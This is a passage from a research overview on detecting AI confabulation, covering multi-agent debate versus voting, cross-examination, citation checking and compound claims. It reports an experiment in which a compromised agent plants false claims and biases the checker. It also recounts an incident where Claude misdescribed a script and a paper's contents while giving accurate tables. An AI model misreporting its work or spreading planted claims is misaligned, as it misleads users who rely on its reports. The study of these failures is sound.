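Discussion gives A and B new information if C can add that a different case appears on the cited page. If C can only repeat that it doesn't recall the case, A and B get very little from the exchange, while C has now been shown that the other two disagree with it.

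Du's team mostly used three copies of ChatGPT and two rounds of debate. Accuracy on 100 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose from 63.9% for a single copy to 71.1% after debate, and a score for the accuracy of short biographies rose from 66.0% to 73.8%. Debate did better than a majority vote on arithmetic, school mathematics and chess, but the team didn't make that comparison on the factual tasks, so the gains there could come from asking several times rather than from the discussion. In some debates, every model ended up confidently affirming the same wrong answer.

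### One cross-examination

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) uses a different procedure, modelled on courtroom cross-examination. An examiner model questions the model that made the claim (the examinee) and looks for contradictions. The same model can fill both roles, with a different prompt for each.

For *Varghese*, the examiner receives the claim and asks questions such as which court decided the case, in what year, and what the passenger complained about. After the examinee answers, the examiner can ask follow-up questions for up to five turns before declaring the claim correct or incorrect. If the examinee has placed the case in two different courts, the contradiction shows that the case was made up.

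When GPT-3 cross-examined its own claims, a single cross-examination caught 65% to 70% of the false ones on four sets of factual questions. Asking GPT-3 "Are you sure?" caught only 18% to 23%. The published figures, combined with GPT-3's accuracy on each set, imply that cross-examination wrongly flagged about 5% of correct claims on the two easier sets and a little under 30% on the two harder ones. The false claims were GPT-3's own mistakes, so this test is closer to everyday confabulation than most. But a cross-examination took six or seven questions on average, and Cohen and colleagues didn't compare it with asking the original question six or seven times.

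In about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had also answered some of the questions wrongly. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a model can hold many false beliefs that agree with one another. An examinee also has access to its earlier answers, so it can keep later ones consistent with an invented story. ChatGPT did something similar when it wrote a whole opinion for the invented case *Varghese*.

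### Debate against voting at equal cost

A debate between three models over three rounds produces nine answers, so the fair comparison is with a majority vote over nine separate answers. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) makes this comparison for 23 openly available models, most of them small. The table shows the average accuracy in per cent when copies of the same model debate or vote.

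| | One answer | Debate | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Debate clearly beats a single answer, but a vote does at least as well. The debates also used 3.4 times as many tokens, because every model has to reread the others' answers in each round. Mixing different models didn't change the result. Across 80 mixed teams of three, debate was about one point less accurate than a vote among the same models, although teams of only strong models did 0.4 points better with debate.

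Discussion led the models to change a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%. Nearly all of the improvement came from the first exchange of answers, so there is little reason to run a debate for more than two rounds.

Technical limits can easily distort comparisons like this. In some of the first runs, the debate transcripts exceeded the models' input limits, and the models returned empty answers, which the scoring program counted as errors. Fixing this shrank debate's deficit in one comparison from 1.8 points to almost nothing. On a set of graduate-level science questions, an error favored debate instead. A limit on reasoning length had cut off some models in the voting condition, and debate's apparent lead of 3.2 points disappeared once the team raised the limit.

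Other studies mostly agree. *Debate or Vote* (2025) attributes most of the gains credited to debate to majority voting. According to Ferreira and colleagues, the paper explains this by treating debate as a martingale, a process whose expected next value is its current value. Discussion then changes individual answers but doesn't make them more accurate on average. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports a slight average advantage for debate, with many wins and losses cancelling out.

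Discussion did help in *MADIAVE* (2025), which tested GPT-4o on inferring unstated product attributes, with ten calls to the model for each method. Debate was right 87.9% of the time, a majority vote 86.7% and a single answer 85.7%. The models can see the product data in this task, so one can point out a detail that another has overlooked. That may be why debate did better, though it beat voting by only about one percentage point.

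### How easily models change their answers

The averages combine changes from wrong to right with changes from right to wrong, and which is more common matters for detection. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) measured only changes from right to wrong. Seven models wrote arguments for the wrong options of MMLU questions. In a new session, a model answered the question. If it was right, it then saw an argument for a wrong option and answered again.

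When models were shown their own arguments anonymously, the share of right answers they abandoned ranged from 17.5% for Qwen3.5-35B to 97.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%. When the prompt added that the model had written the argument in an earlier session, the average rate rose by 7.1 percentage points, and Qwen3.5-4B's rose by 18.7. Khullar and colleagues found that naming the author made little difference when models rated code, so the effect of naming the author seems to depend on the task.

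When the argument came from another model, which model was being challenged explained 77% of the variation in flip rates, and which model wrote the argument explained 12%. The models that were hardest to sway also tended to write the most persuasive wrong arguments. In a mixed panel, a strong model that is wrong may therefore lead weaker ones to abandon a right answer.

The subject also mattered. Averaged over the models, right answers flipped 21% of the time in elementary mathematics and 75% in professional law. A model can test an argument about arithmetic by redoing the sum, but it often has no way to test one about a legal rule. However, the researchers switched off the models' reasoning modes, so right answers might flip less often in normal use.

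Du and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT was hard to persuade when all its copies had given the same answer, and suggested that how easily a model is persuaded might indicate how sure it is of a fact. This would help detect confabulated claims only if models gave up false claims more readily than true ones. Llama-3.1-8B gives up nearly every claim, so a change in its answer is almost no evidence that the original claim was false.

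*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) measured both how peers' answers mislead a model and how they correct it. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions, saw the answers of six simulated peers with no reasons given, and then answered again.

| | Peers split | Peers unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers changed to wrong (peers unanimously wrong) | 15.6% | 62.9% |
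| Wrong answers changed to right (peers unanimously right) | 32.7% | 51.5% |

Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct, because a unanimous panel misled them 47 points more often than a split panel did but corrected them only 19 points more often. However, the split panel already favoured the right answer, since three of its six peers gave that answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. The gap is much smaller for the unanimous panels alone, which misled models 62.9% of the time and corrected them 51.5% of the time. Some of that gap probably exists because the questions a model first gets wrong are harder. It seems safer to conclude that these models follow a unanimous group in either direction, and that they differ greatly in how often. Qwen2.5-7B followed it almost every time, whereas Gemma-2-9B seldom did.

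Asking the models to reflect before settling on an answer made them change their answers less often, but not more selectively. Harmful changes fell from 63.9% to 41.2% when the panel was unanimously wrong, and helpful changes fell from 52.7% to 33.4% when it was unanimously right.

In the same experiment, when all six peers gave the same wrong answer, 56.8% of initially wrong answers changed to match it, compared with 20.7% when the peers were split. This is a problem for detection because discussion can remove the disagreement that would have signalled an error without correcting the error.

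### When most of the group starts out wrong

A group could avoid this harm by keeping the good revisions and blocking the bad ones. Hu (2026, Illinois Institute of Technology) points out in *One Axis, No Brake* that a revision does harm exactly when the original answer was right. A filter for bad revisions therefore has to determine whether the original answer was right, as a self-audit must. Across six model families, the best signals Hu found for this had an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.89.

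Hu then let groups of 6 to 24 models revise their answers over three rounds. The models saw how many peers had chosen each option and, in some runs, the peers' average confidence, but no arguments. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, groups that started mostly right ended with the right answer 71% to 100% of the time, depending on the run. Groups that started mostly wrong ended with the right answer 0% to 32% of the time, and often settled confidently on a wrong one. Adding more models or showing the peers' confidence made no difference. Groups of different models were less accurate than their best member.

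A simple formula gives the share of models that must start out right for the group to end up right:

$$p^* = \frac{\mu r}{1 + \mu r}$$

Here μ is the share of the wrong models that hold the most popular wrong answer, and r is the wrong models' average confidence divided by the right models'. The idea is that the right answer wins if its supporters outweigh the largest group behind a wrong one. Hu measured averages of about 0.61 for μ and 0.95 for r, which puts the threshold at 0.37, close to where the right answer began to win in the real groups.

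If the models can only accept or reject a claim, all the models that are wrong give the same answer, so μ is 1 and the threshold rises to about one half. Discussion would then mostly confirm the majority answer from the first vote. In the *Varghese* example, two of the three models start out wrong, so the formula predicts that C will switch to their answer.

Hu also reports that a unanimously wrong panel causes about 2.2 times as many harmful revisions as a mixed one, and recommends peers whose errors are less correlated. However, the experiment varied the votes a model saw, not which models cast them. It is good evidence for showing a model any dissent that exists, but it did not test whether using different models produces dissent.

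### How an invented claim spreads

In Hu's groups, models chose among fixed options. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, follows false claims in written answers and treats them much like an infection. The probability that model i adopts a claim from model j is

$$P_{ij} = \sigma(\beta_1 c_j - \beta_2 D_{ij} + \beta_3 S_{ij})$$

where c is the confidence attached to the claim, D is how much the two models' answers differ in meaning, and S is the influence that j has through its place in the network. The βs are weights, and σ converts the total into a probability. No term depends on whether the claim is true.

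The reproduction number, R, is the sum of these probabilities for each model, averaged over all the models. It is roughly the number of further models that pick up an invented claim from one that holds it. If six models each read the other five and adopt a claim from each with probability 0.2, R is 5 × 0.2 = 1 and the claim barely persists. If each model reads only its two neighbours in a ring, R is 0.4 and the claim should die out.

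Jamshidi tested six agents built from GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max on 1,317 factual questions over five rounds. Without interference, the share of false claims fell slightly, to 0.94 times its initial level. When one compromised agent planted false claims in the first round, it grew to 1.28 times that level. Under attack, false claims spread least in a ring and most in a network where a few agents were connected to many others. The measure R is only a rough guide to this spread, because in the ring it was 0.86, which should mean decline, yet the share of false claims grew by 18%.

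One defence checked claims externally, gave unreliable agents less weight and cut off the worst of them. It reduced the overall share of false claims from 11.8% to 7.2%, but these figures don't separate the effect of the external check from that of the other two measures. False claims grew fastest, with a growth factor of 1.45, when the attacker biased the checker towards accepting unsupported claims, so the group did depend on the checker.

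### What the exchange has to contain

Hu's groups rarely recovered from a bad start, but Ferreira and colleagues' mixed teams overturned 63.7% of their wrong first-round majorities. Differences in the tasks and models may explain some of the contrast. Another likely reason is that Ferreira's models read one another's reasoning, which can contain a step a model missed. Hu's models saw only a count of votes, sometimes with the voters' average confidence.

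Reasoning helps only if the reader can check it, as the flip rates in law show. For an invented citation, evidence from outside the models, such as a search of the court records, helps a discussion most. Hu also argues that a group needs outside evidence to correct its errors, but didn't test retrieval.

It makes sense to record each model's vote before the models discuss a claim, because disagreement is a warning sign and discussion may remove it. Discussion can then help show why the models disagree and what to look up. If they end up agreeing but none of them has produced a new fact, the agreement deserves little more trust than the first vote.

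There is little evidence on free-text claims. Du and colleagues scored biographies by asking ChatGPT whether each fact on a reference list agreed with the text, so an invented award that the list didn't cover did not lower the score. Ferreira and colleagues checked the claims in the biographies themselves. Of the claims that the reference articles confirmed or refuted, 54.6% were right when one model wrote alone, 55.6% after a debate and 64.6% with nine separate biographies. The last figure pools claims from all nine texts, while the debate figure pools claims from only three, which favours the separate biographies. The judges were also language models, and they often disagreed with one another. Both experiments measured whether discussion makes a text more accurate, not how many invented claims a debating panel would catch in an existing text.

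## What does looking up documents settle, and what does it leave open?

Self-audits, fresh critiques and panels all tend to miss errors that come from gaps in training. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detection, points to the same limit. The models that made up the least when writing also tended to locate made-up passages most accurately, which suggests that both tasks draw on the same knowledge.

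A document check adds outside information, so Brilliant's limit on repeated audits no longer applies. But the search has to find the right page and the judge has to read it correctly, and even then the page may be wrong.

### From a claim to a verdict

Most current methods build on FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced in 2023. It splits a long text into atomic claims, compares each one with Wikipedia, and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. SAFE, which Wei, Yang and colleagues published in 2024, checks claims against Google search results instead. A model writes a search query for a claim, reads the results, and uses them to write the next query. After five rounds, the model decides whether the results support the claim. SAFE uses only the snippets on the results page, not the full pages.

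Newer methods open the cited pages. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes one that checks the citations in chatbot answers. A citation can fail because the source does not exist, as with *Varghese*, the invented ruling in the Avianca brief, or because a real source does not support the claim. For example, a chatbot correctly cited a paper on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, but wrote that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

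1. Extract the claim. A model pulls out each statement together with its citation. If it kept only the citation, the check would confirm that the SimpleQA paper exists and miss the false description. HalluHard's extractor also skips statements without a citation, so an invention with no source attached never reaches the judge.
2. Write a query. A query that repeats the claim tends to bring back pages that use the same words. A search for *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* now finds plenty of pages, because journalists wrote about the fake case, and a careless judge could mistake them for confirmation.
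3. Retrieve. A search engine can return only what is in its index. HalluHard's judge rejected one correct legal citation because it found the court's opinion online but nothing that confirmed the volume and page number. At this step, a real case that the index lacks looks the same as *Varghese*.
4. Open the source. A snippet about SimpleQA might mention its wide range of topics and leave out the rule about unchanging answers. HalluHard's judge downloads web pages and PDFs and keeps about 1,500 words of the most relevant text. The decisive sentence can still fall outside that selection.
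5. Compare. The judge decides whether the source exists as cited and, separately, whether it says what the claim attributes to it. *Varghese* fails on the first point and the SimpleQA claim on the second.
6. Return a verdict. The usual options are supported, contradicted and not found. HalluHard has only two, and counts a citation it can't find as a hallucination. It sets aside claims whose source wouldn't load and statements in which the chatbot says it is unsure.

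The comparison in step 5 depends heavily on how strict the judge is. HalluHard's judge rejected a real article because the citation gave its last page as 644 instead of 645. It also rejected a fair paraphrase of a psychologist's advice to teachers because the chatbot had added sample questions for physics lessons that are not in the book. In another case it was too lenient, accepting a trademark ruling as the source of a general rule about puns when a human reader found that the court had made a narrower point about the spelling "Fish-Fri".

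### What is left after a web search

HalluHard starts from 950 questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second model asks two follow-up questions in each conversation, and the chatbot is told to cite a source for every factual claim. For each of the first three subjects, Fan and colleagues used 100 conversations and checked up to five claims per answer, for a maximum of 1,500 claims per subject. Citations are rare in programming answers, so the judge looked for non-existent packages and functions and marked the whole answer as hallucinated if it found one.

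To test the judge, two postgraduates independently labelled about 120 claims from ten answers about research papers, which took them around ten hours. The table shows the percentage of the time each judge agreed with the labels the postgraduates settled on.

| | Does the source exist as cited? | Does it say what the claim says? |
|---|---|---|
| The two people with each other | 93.5 | 92.5 |
| HalluHard's judge | 97.0 | 87.9 |
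| OpenAI's web search | 98.0 | 84.9 |
| SAFE | 94.0 | 81.8 |

Search snippets are nearly enough to establish that a source exists. Opening the source helps establish what it says, though the six-point gap between SAFE and HalluHard's judge amounts to only about seven claims. Fan and colleagues looked at the cases that HalluHard's judge got right and SAFE got wrong. In half of them SAFE had too little text, and in the rest the two judges differed in strictness.

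This comparison is the closest these studies come to measuring how much documents help a judge. But SAFE and HalluHard's judge also search differently, and neither had to judge the claims from memory. A cleaner test would give one judge the same claims with and without the retrieved pages.

Fan and colleagues also had a person review 100 of the judge's decisions on legal claims. The person agreed with 94% of the verdicts on whether the source exists and 86% of those on what it says. These figures could be a little high, because people may be more inclined to accept a finished verdict than to reach the same one from scratch. Agreement rates also don't distinguish missed errors from false alarms.

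The next table gives the hallucination rates, in per cent, for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search.

| | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

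Claude and GPT-5.2 were leading models at the start of 2026. Both are now about a year old, and newer models may well do better. Web search roughly halved Claude's average rate of failed claims and lowered GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter, but about 30% of claims still failed in the best result. With search, the rate rose slightly for GPT-5.2 on legal questions and for Claude on programming.

After search, most of the remaining errors are misdescriptions of correctly cited sources. On research questions, search cut the share of claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. The share whose content the source did not support fell proportionally less, from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude and from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. This second share includes claims with bad references, because the judge was instructed to count them as unsupported in content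 too. Excluding those claims, Claude misdescribed about 24% of the sources it had cited correctly, and GPT-5.2 about 48%.

Checking only that a source exists would therefore catch about a quarter of Claude's failures on research questions and an eighth of GPT-5.2's. Looking up the case names is a good first step for a brief like the one in the Avianca case, which was written without any search, but checking text from a chatbot that searches the web mostly means reading the sources.

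HalluHard's judge fails a claim if the source supports only part of it, so some failed claims are true but have the wrong source. The models also could not open PDFs from the links they found, which affects research papers most. Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT-5.2 cited more papers, and Fan and colleagues think this probably explains the difference between them. A model can lower its failure rate by citing pages that are easy to read, even if they are not the best sources.

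The result also shows that searching the web while writing doesn't replace checking the claims afterwards. Both models could search when they wrote these claims, but a judge built on the smaller GPT-5-mini still found the failures by taking one claim at a time and reading the sources it cites. This cost about a third as much as using OpenAI's own web search for the same job.

### When the search finds nothing

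When a chatbot has to cite sources, the checker at least knows where to look. But most claims have no citation, and many are about subjects on which little has been published.

Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMPEDIA*, had three models write encyclopedias from memory. GPT-5-mini started with an article on the engineer Vannevar Bush, then wrote articles on the subjects it linked to, and continued following links in this way until it had about a million articles. The researchers split a sample of articles into 20,092 atomic claims about 2,010 subjects. A small model, GPT-4.1-nano, compared each claim with Wikipedia or with a selection of reputable websites. The search used only the subject's name, so the article's wording could not influence the evidence, but such a broad search may miss a page that covers a particular detail.

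The table shows the results for GPT-5-mini, in per cent.

| Links from the first article | Subjects that Wikipedia covers | Claims supported | Claims contradicted | Claims not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 94.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 84 | 80.3 | 0.6 | 19.1 |
| 6 | 51 | 56.0 | 1.0 | 43.0 |
| Random sample of all subjects | 56.7 | 68.4 | 1.2 | 30.5 |

As the subjects become more obscure, the share of claims supported by outside evidence falls from 94% to 56%, while the contradicted share never exceeds 2%. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model doesn't produce more false claims about obscure subjects, and that support falls because the evidence doesn't cover the model's knowledge of them.

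The figures do not establish this. To contradict an invented detail, a checker needs a page that covers it, and Wikipedia has no article on half of the subjects six links out. Invented claims about those subjects therefore end up in the "not settled" column with obscure true ones. Leaving aside mistakes by the judge, the share of claims in that row that are true could be anything from 56% to 99%. Elsewhere in the paper, Saeed and Razniewski write, more carefully, that the evidence is not enough to distinguish rare knowledge from plausible invention.

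When a checker finds little about a claim, there is some reason to suspect that the model invented it. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked several models 350 short questions, some about real but little-known artworks and papers and others about made-up ones. The models often declined to answer about the made-up items but tended to guess about the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model has learned a little about an obscure subject, enough to make a guess worthwhile but not enough to get it right. If that is correct, models guess most about obscure subjects, which are also the hardest for a checker to find documents on.

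The share of claims left unsettled also depends on which sources the checker uses. The audit includes ten claims from GPT-5-mini's article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Wikipedia supported four and left six unsettled, but the selected websites supported five of those six.

A failed search is stronger evidence against a claim when the index is more complete. Suppose 100 of 1,000 citations are invented and the search never finds an invented one. If the index contains 98% of the real sources, the search fails for 18 real citations and all 100 invented ones, so 85% of the missing citations are invented. If the index contains 57% of the real sources, about the share of GPT-5-mini's subjects that Wikipedia covers, the search fails for 387 real citations and the same 100 invented ones, so only 21% of the missing citations are invented.

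A failed search is strong evidence against something that a nearly complete register ought to list, such as a published court decision or a paper with a registered identifier. Nobody keeps a register of most details, such as what an engineer did in a particular year, so failing to find one barely changes the odds that it is true.

A study's error rate can change greatly depending on how it treats unsettled claims. In the random sample from LLMPEDIA, the error rate is 1.2% if only contradicted claims count as errors and about 32% if unsettled ones count too. HalluHard's strict rule is reasonable for citations, since a citation that a careful search can't find is useless to a reader. But the same rule would flag many true statements if it were applied to uncited claims about obscure subjects.

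The safest course is to keep "not found" as a separate verdict and record which indexes the checker searched. It is often worth searching again elsewhere, since Naser's web search recovered eight real references that way. If that fails too, an editor can ask the writer for a source or cut the sentence without deciding whether it is false.

### Claims with a source that are still wrong

A claim that passes a document check has support, but that support may be wrong. In *AgenticFinBench*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) assess support and truth separately. They gave 230 real finance questions to 18 AI agents (models together with the programs that give them tools) and recorded what each agent retrieved and calculated. A model then audited every factual claim in the answers in two stages. It first looked for support in the agent's record and called the claim grounded if it found any. It then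 decided whether the claim was true, searching for further sources if the record was insufficient or contradictory.

Four claims from the audit show how the two stages can combine.

| Claim | In the agent's record? | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the toy company Pop Mart have risen 16.6% this year | No, the record implies a fall of about 17% | No |
| The cost of capital includes the return that investors demand | No | Yes |
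| Core property assets yield 5% to 5.5% when interest rates are high | No | Unsettled, since most sources give higher yields but a few deals came close |
| Inflation averaged about 3% a year from 1915 to 1970 | Yes, in a set of reading notes | No, about 2.5% |

The last claim is grounded but wrong. A user asked about a chapter of Benjamin Graham's book *The Intelligent Investor*, and the agent found somebody's notes on it. The notes gave 3% as the historical average, but in the book it is Graham's assumption about the future. A judge that compared the answer with the notes would pass it, and so would a panel of judges reading the same notes.

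*AgenticFinBench* defines a hallucination as a claim that is both ungrounded and false, so the inflation error doesn't count as one. The published figures for the 18 agents add up to 231 claims that were grounded but false and roughly 1,270 that were ungrounded and false, so about 15% of the errors the audit found had a source behind them. For Claude Opus 5.5 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's own program, the share was about 44% (40 of about 91).

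The true number is probably larger. If the agent's record seemed sufficient, the auditor could rely on it for the second stage too, so it would usually miss an error in a consistent, respectable-looking source. In a sample of 1,372 ungrounded claims, financial experts agreed with the auditor's verdicts on truth 91.6% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another. Because the sample included no grounded claims, that figure doesn't measure how well the auditor catches errors that come with a source.

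The reverse mistake, treating an ungrounded claim as false, would be far more common. Between 43% and 91% of the ungrounded claims were true, depending on the agent. Many were background knowledge, like the definition of the cost of capital, which the agent didn't need to look up.

Under this narrow definition, the hallucination rates are far lower than HalluHard's, ranging from 0.03% to 2.38% of claims. Because the answers are long, up to 47% of an agent's answers still contain at least one hallucination. Newer models and different questions may explain some of the gap with HalluHard. But the two rates also measure different things, because HalluHard counts any claim not fully supported by its cited source as a hallucination, while this audit counts only claims it can refute.

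Searching more pages may not expose an error in a source, because websites copy from one another and a popular myth can appear on many more pages than its correction. Ten pages that repeat one mistake are no better as evidence than ten judges that all miss the same kind of error. Tracing the claim to its original source works better. The auditor, which is instructed to prefer official documents and original data to other pages, found the inflation error by opening Graham's book.

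### Facts about files the model could have read

The Pop Mart claim has a different cause. The agent, which ran on the Chinese model Kimi K3, had already retrieved a bank report and a share price that contradicted its figure. A model can also describe a file it never opened.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, describes a case he came across by accident in September 2026, while preparing the paper with help from Claude Fable 5, one of the models it tests. Claude gave him accurate tables of results taken from the project's files. In the same session, it wrote just as confidently when it misdescribed one of the project's scripts, wrongly said the paper had no test of multi-step questions, and listed objections that hostile reviewers might raise, based on a design it hadn't checked.

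Sánchez noticed that parts of the account didn't fit together and checked the files. When he confronted Claude, it replied, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." The files are better evidence than this admission, since models sometimes admit to things they haven't done. One incident can't show how often this happens, but this one occurred in ordinary work, whereas most experiments use planted errors or quiz questions. A document check would have caught at least the first two claims, because the script and the paper were both available.

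Because the tables were accurate, a checker who tested a few of the numbers could easily have trusted the explanation too. This is a reason to check every claim rather than a sample of the easiest ones.

Sánchez's main experiment tests whether models can find an answer among many irrelevant files. He wrote a collection of fictional financial documents and 41 questions that require combining facts from several of them. Six models from different companies answered each question three times with only the relevant files and three times with the whole collection. Accuracy fell from 83–89% with only the relevant files to 68–81% with the whole collection, and the models made 1.6 to 3.2 times as many tool calls.

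Sánchez later found that two of the questions were faulty. Without them, the drop is statistically clear for only two of the six models, Qwen3.8-Max and Gemini 3.1 Pro. His grading program had also marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, such as "$8.4M" when the answer key had "$8.4 million".

Even with the documents available, the models tended to fail on the same questions. The average correlation between two models' results was 0.43 with the original grading and 0.21 after a provisional regrading. Both numbers come from only 41 questions, but they suggest that models on a panel still share some errors when they have access to the documents. Several models may miss the same file or misread the same clause. The models' confidence wasn't a reliable warning of errors either. When given the whole collection, they reported confidence of at least 80 out of 100 for 72% of their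 wrong answers, or about half after regrading.

Sánchez proposes requiring a receipt for every claim. A receipt points to an exact place in a fixed copy of a file, which readers must be able to open and compare with the claim, whereas a citation is whatever reference the model supplies. Claude could have given a receipt for each number in its tables. To give one for its description of the script, it would have had to open the script, and the description would have turned out to be wrong.

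Like any other document check, a receipt can lead to a file that contains an error. A receipt for the inflation figure would lead to the reading notes, where the figure is indeed 3%. A program traced 420 figures in the tables of Sánchez's paper back to the stored result files, and every one matched, including the accuracy scores that the faulty grading had made too low.

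## Which checks can settle a claim made of several parts?

A receipt ties one statement to one place in a file, but many sentences in research summaries and legal briefs state several facts and a connection between them. Take this sentence about Song's Cross-Context Review experiment:

*In 2026, Song had Claude review 30 texts and showed that a fresh session scores higher than a second self-review because its context is shorter.*

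The sentence correctly states that Song published the experiment in 2026, that Claude reviewed 30 texts, that the fresh session scored higher, and that it had a shorter context. But Song didn't show that the shorter context caused the higher score. The fresh session also lacked the earlier conversation and often used another language, and either difference could have been the reason.

Every part of the sentence is true, and only the relation between the parts is false. If the sentence had read "300 texts", one part would be false, and anyone who looked up the number could correct it.

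### One claim, four checks

In a self-audit, Claude can check the number of texts against Song's paper only if the paper is in the conversation. If Claude wrote the sentence from memory, asking it repeatedly might still expose an invented sample size. This is less likely to expose the invented cause, because a shorter context is an obvious explanation and Claude may well give it every time.

A fresh session without the paper can't confirm the sample or the scores either, but it could find a weakness in the causal claim. A new session differs from an old one in more than length, and a critic can notice this without any information about Song.

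A panel can help with the facts if one of its members learned about the paper in training. But it has to decide whether to vote on the whole sentence or on each part, because the two votes can give opposite results. Suppose each of three models doubts a different part:

| | Sample | Result | Cause | Whole claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Model B | accepts | rejects | accepts | rejects |
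| Model C | rejects | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Majority | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects |

A panel of models that votes only on the parts of a claim can pass a claim that every model rejects as a whole, since a majority may still accept each part. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox, because it can also happen in a court with several judges.

A document check can settle the four facts once it finds the paper, but the cause is harder to check. Song cites research showing that models use long inputs less reliably, and a careless judge could accept that passage as support, although it concerns other experiments. To reject the claimed cause, the judge has to compare the conditions in Song's experiment and notice that they differ in several ways.

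### How errors add up over four parts

Suppose that a model writes sentences containing four facts each, that it gets each fact right 95% of the time, and that its errors are independent. It then gets all four right 0.95⁴ = 81% of the time, so nearly one sentence in five contains an error even though only one fact in twenty is wrong. If the errors are not independent, the share of entirely correct sentences can range from 80%, when no sentence contains more than one error, to 95%, when an error in one fact always means that all four are wrong.

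False alarms add up in the same way. If a check wrongly flags 3% of correct parts and rejects a claim when it flags any part, it will reject 1 − 0.97⁴ = 11.5% of correct four-part claims. In a batch of 900 such claims, that is about 103 false alarms, compared with 27 if each claim had only one part.

The catch rate improves much less. Suppose the check flags 70% of false parts and wrongly flags 3% of true ones. If one of the four parts is false, the check rejects the claim with probability 1 − 0.3 × 0.97³ = 72.6%. The extra 2.6 percentage points come from cases where the check misses the false part but wrongly flags a true one.

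Other rules for combining the verdicts produce fewer false alarms but can miss almost all errors. Under a majority rule, the same check would reject the claim only if it flagged at least three of the four parts, which has a probability of about 0.2%. *CREDENCE* (2026), which presents a method for splitting claims, describes its rule in two incompatible ways. One passage uses the majority verdict, and another rejects a claim if the evidence refutes any part. If the evidence refutes one of a claim's three parts, these rules give opposite answers.

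*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) scores each part from 0 to 1 and takes the harmonic mean, an average that low scores pull down sharply. If three parts score 0.9 and one scores 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.70 but the harmonic mean is 0.30, below the cut-off of 0.5, so the claim fails. If the weak part scores 0.3, however, the harmonic mean is 0.60 and the claim passes. Using the lowest score would be the more obvious choice, but then one mistake by the checker could decide the verdict.

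None of these rules tests the "because" unless somebody lists it as a fifth part.

### Checking the most prominent part

A model can also judge a compound claim as a whole. *When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) argues that models then tend to check only the part that the evidence addresses most directly, and accept the whole claim if that part holds. A strict checker would accept the claim only if the evidence supported every part.

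Most benchmarks can't distinguish the shortcut from strict checking. Their false claims usually contain one altered detail, such as a changed number or a reversed trend, and that detail is also the most prominent part. Both methods therefore reject the claim. Liu and colleagues constructed claims on which the two methods give different answers:

1. They took a true claim and its source from an existing benchmark. The sources were clinical trial reports, tables from scientific papers, and charts.
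2. GPT-5-mini wrote eleven true statements about the source, in three layers. Five were plain observations, three combined at least two observations each, and three drew conclusions from at least two of those combinations.
3. It altered one of the six higher-level statements and left the observations unchanged.
4. It wrote a false claim that followed from the altered statement.
5. One of the researchers discarded claims that were ambiguous or accidentally true. This left 583 of 685.

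In one example, a breast cancer trial accepted only Japanese women with tumours larger than 2 cm. The false claim has the right disease and tumour size but wrongly includes women of any geographic or ethnic background. In another example, a chart shows that one system clearly beats a baseline at one noise level, but the false claim is that it does so at most noise levels.

The team tested eight commercial models, giving them the relevant source each time. The table shows the percentage of the benchmark's ordinary false claims that each model rejected, followed by the percentage of the new false claims it rejected.

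| | Clinical trials | Tables | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.1 → 88.7 | 93.0 → 91.0 | 92.5 → 87.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.1 → 84.7 | 92.0 → 82.5 | 84.5 → 73.4 |
| o4-mini | 91.1 → 76.8 | 88.0 → 77.0 | 87.8 → 63.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.1 → 73.4 | 81.0 → 67.0 | 59.2 → 50.7 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.6 → 73.9 | 89.0 → 74.0 | 87.3 → 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6 → 82.3 | 91.5 → 83.5 | 90.6 → 76.1 |
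| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.6 → 86.2 | 92.5 → 89.5 | 94.8 → 83.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.1 → 84.7 | 90.5 → 87.5 | 91.1 → 85.9 |

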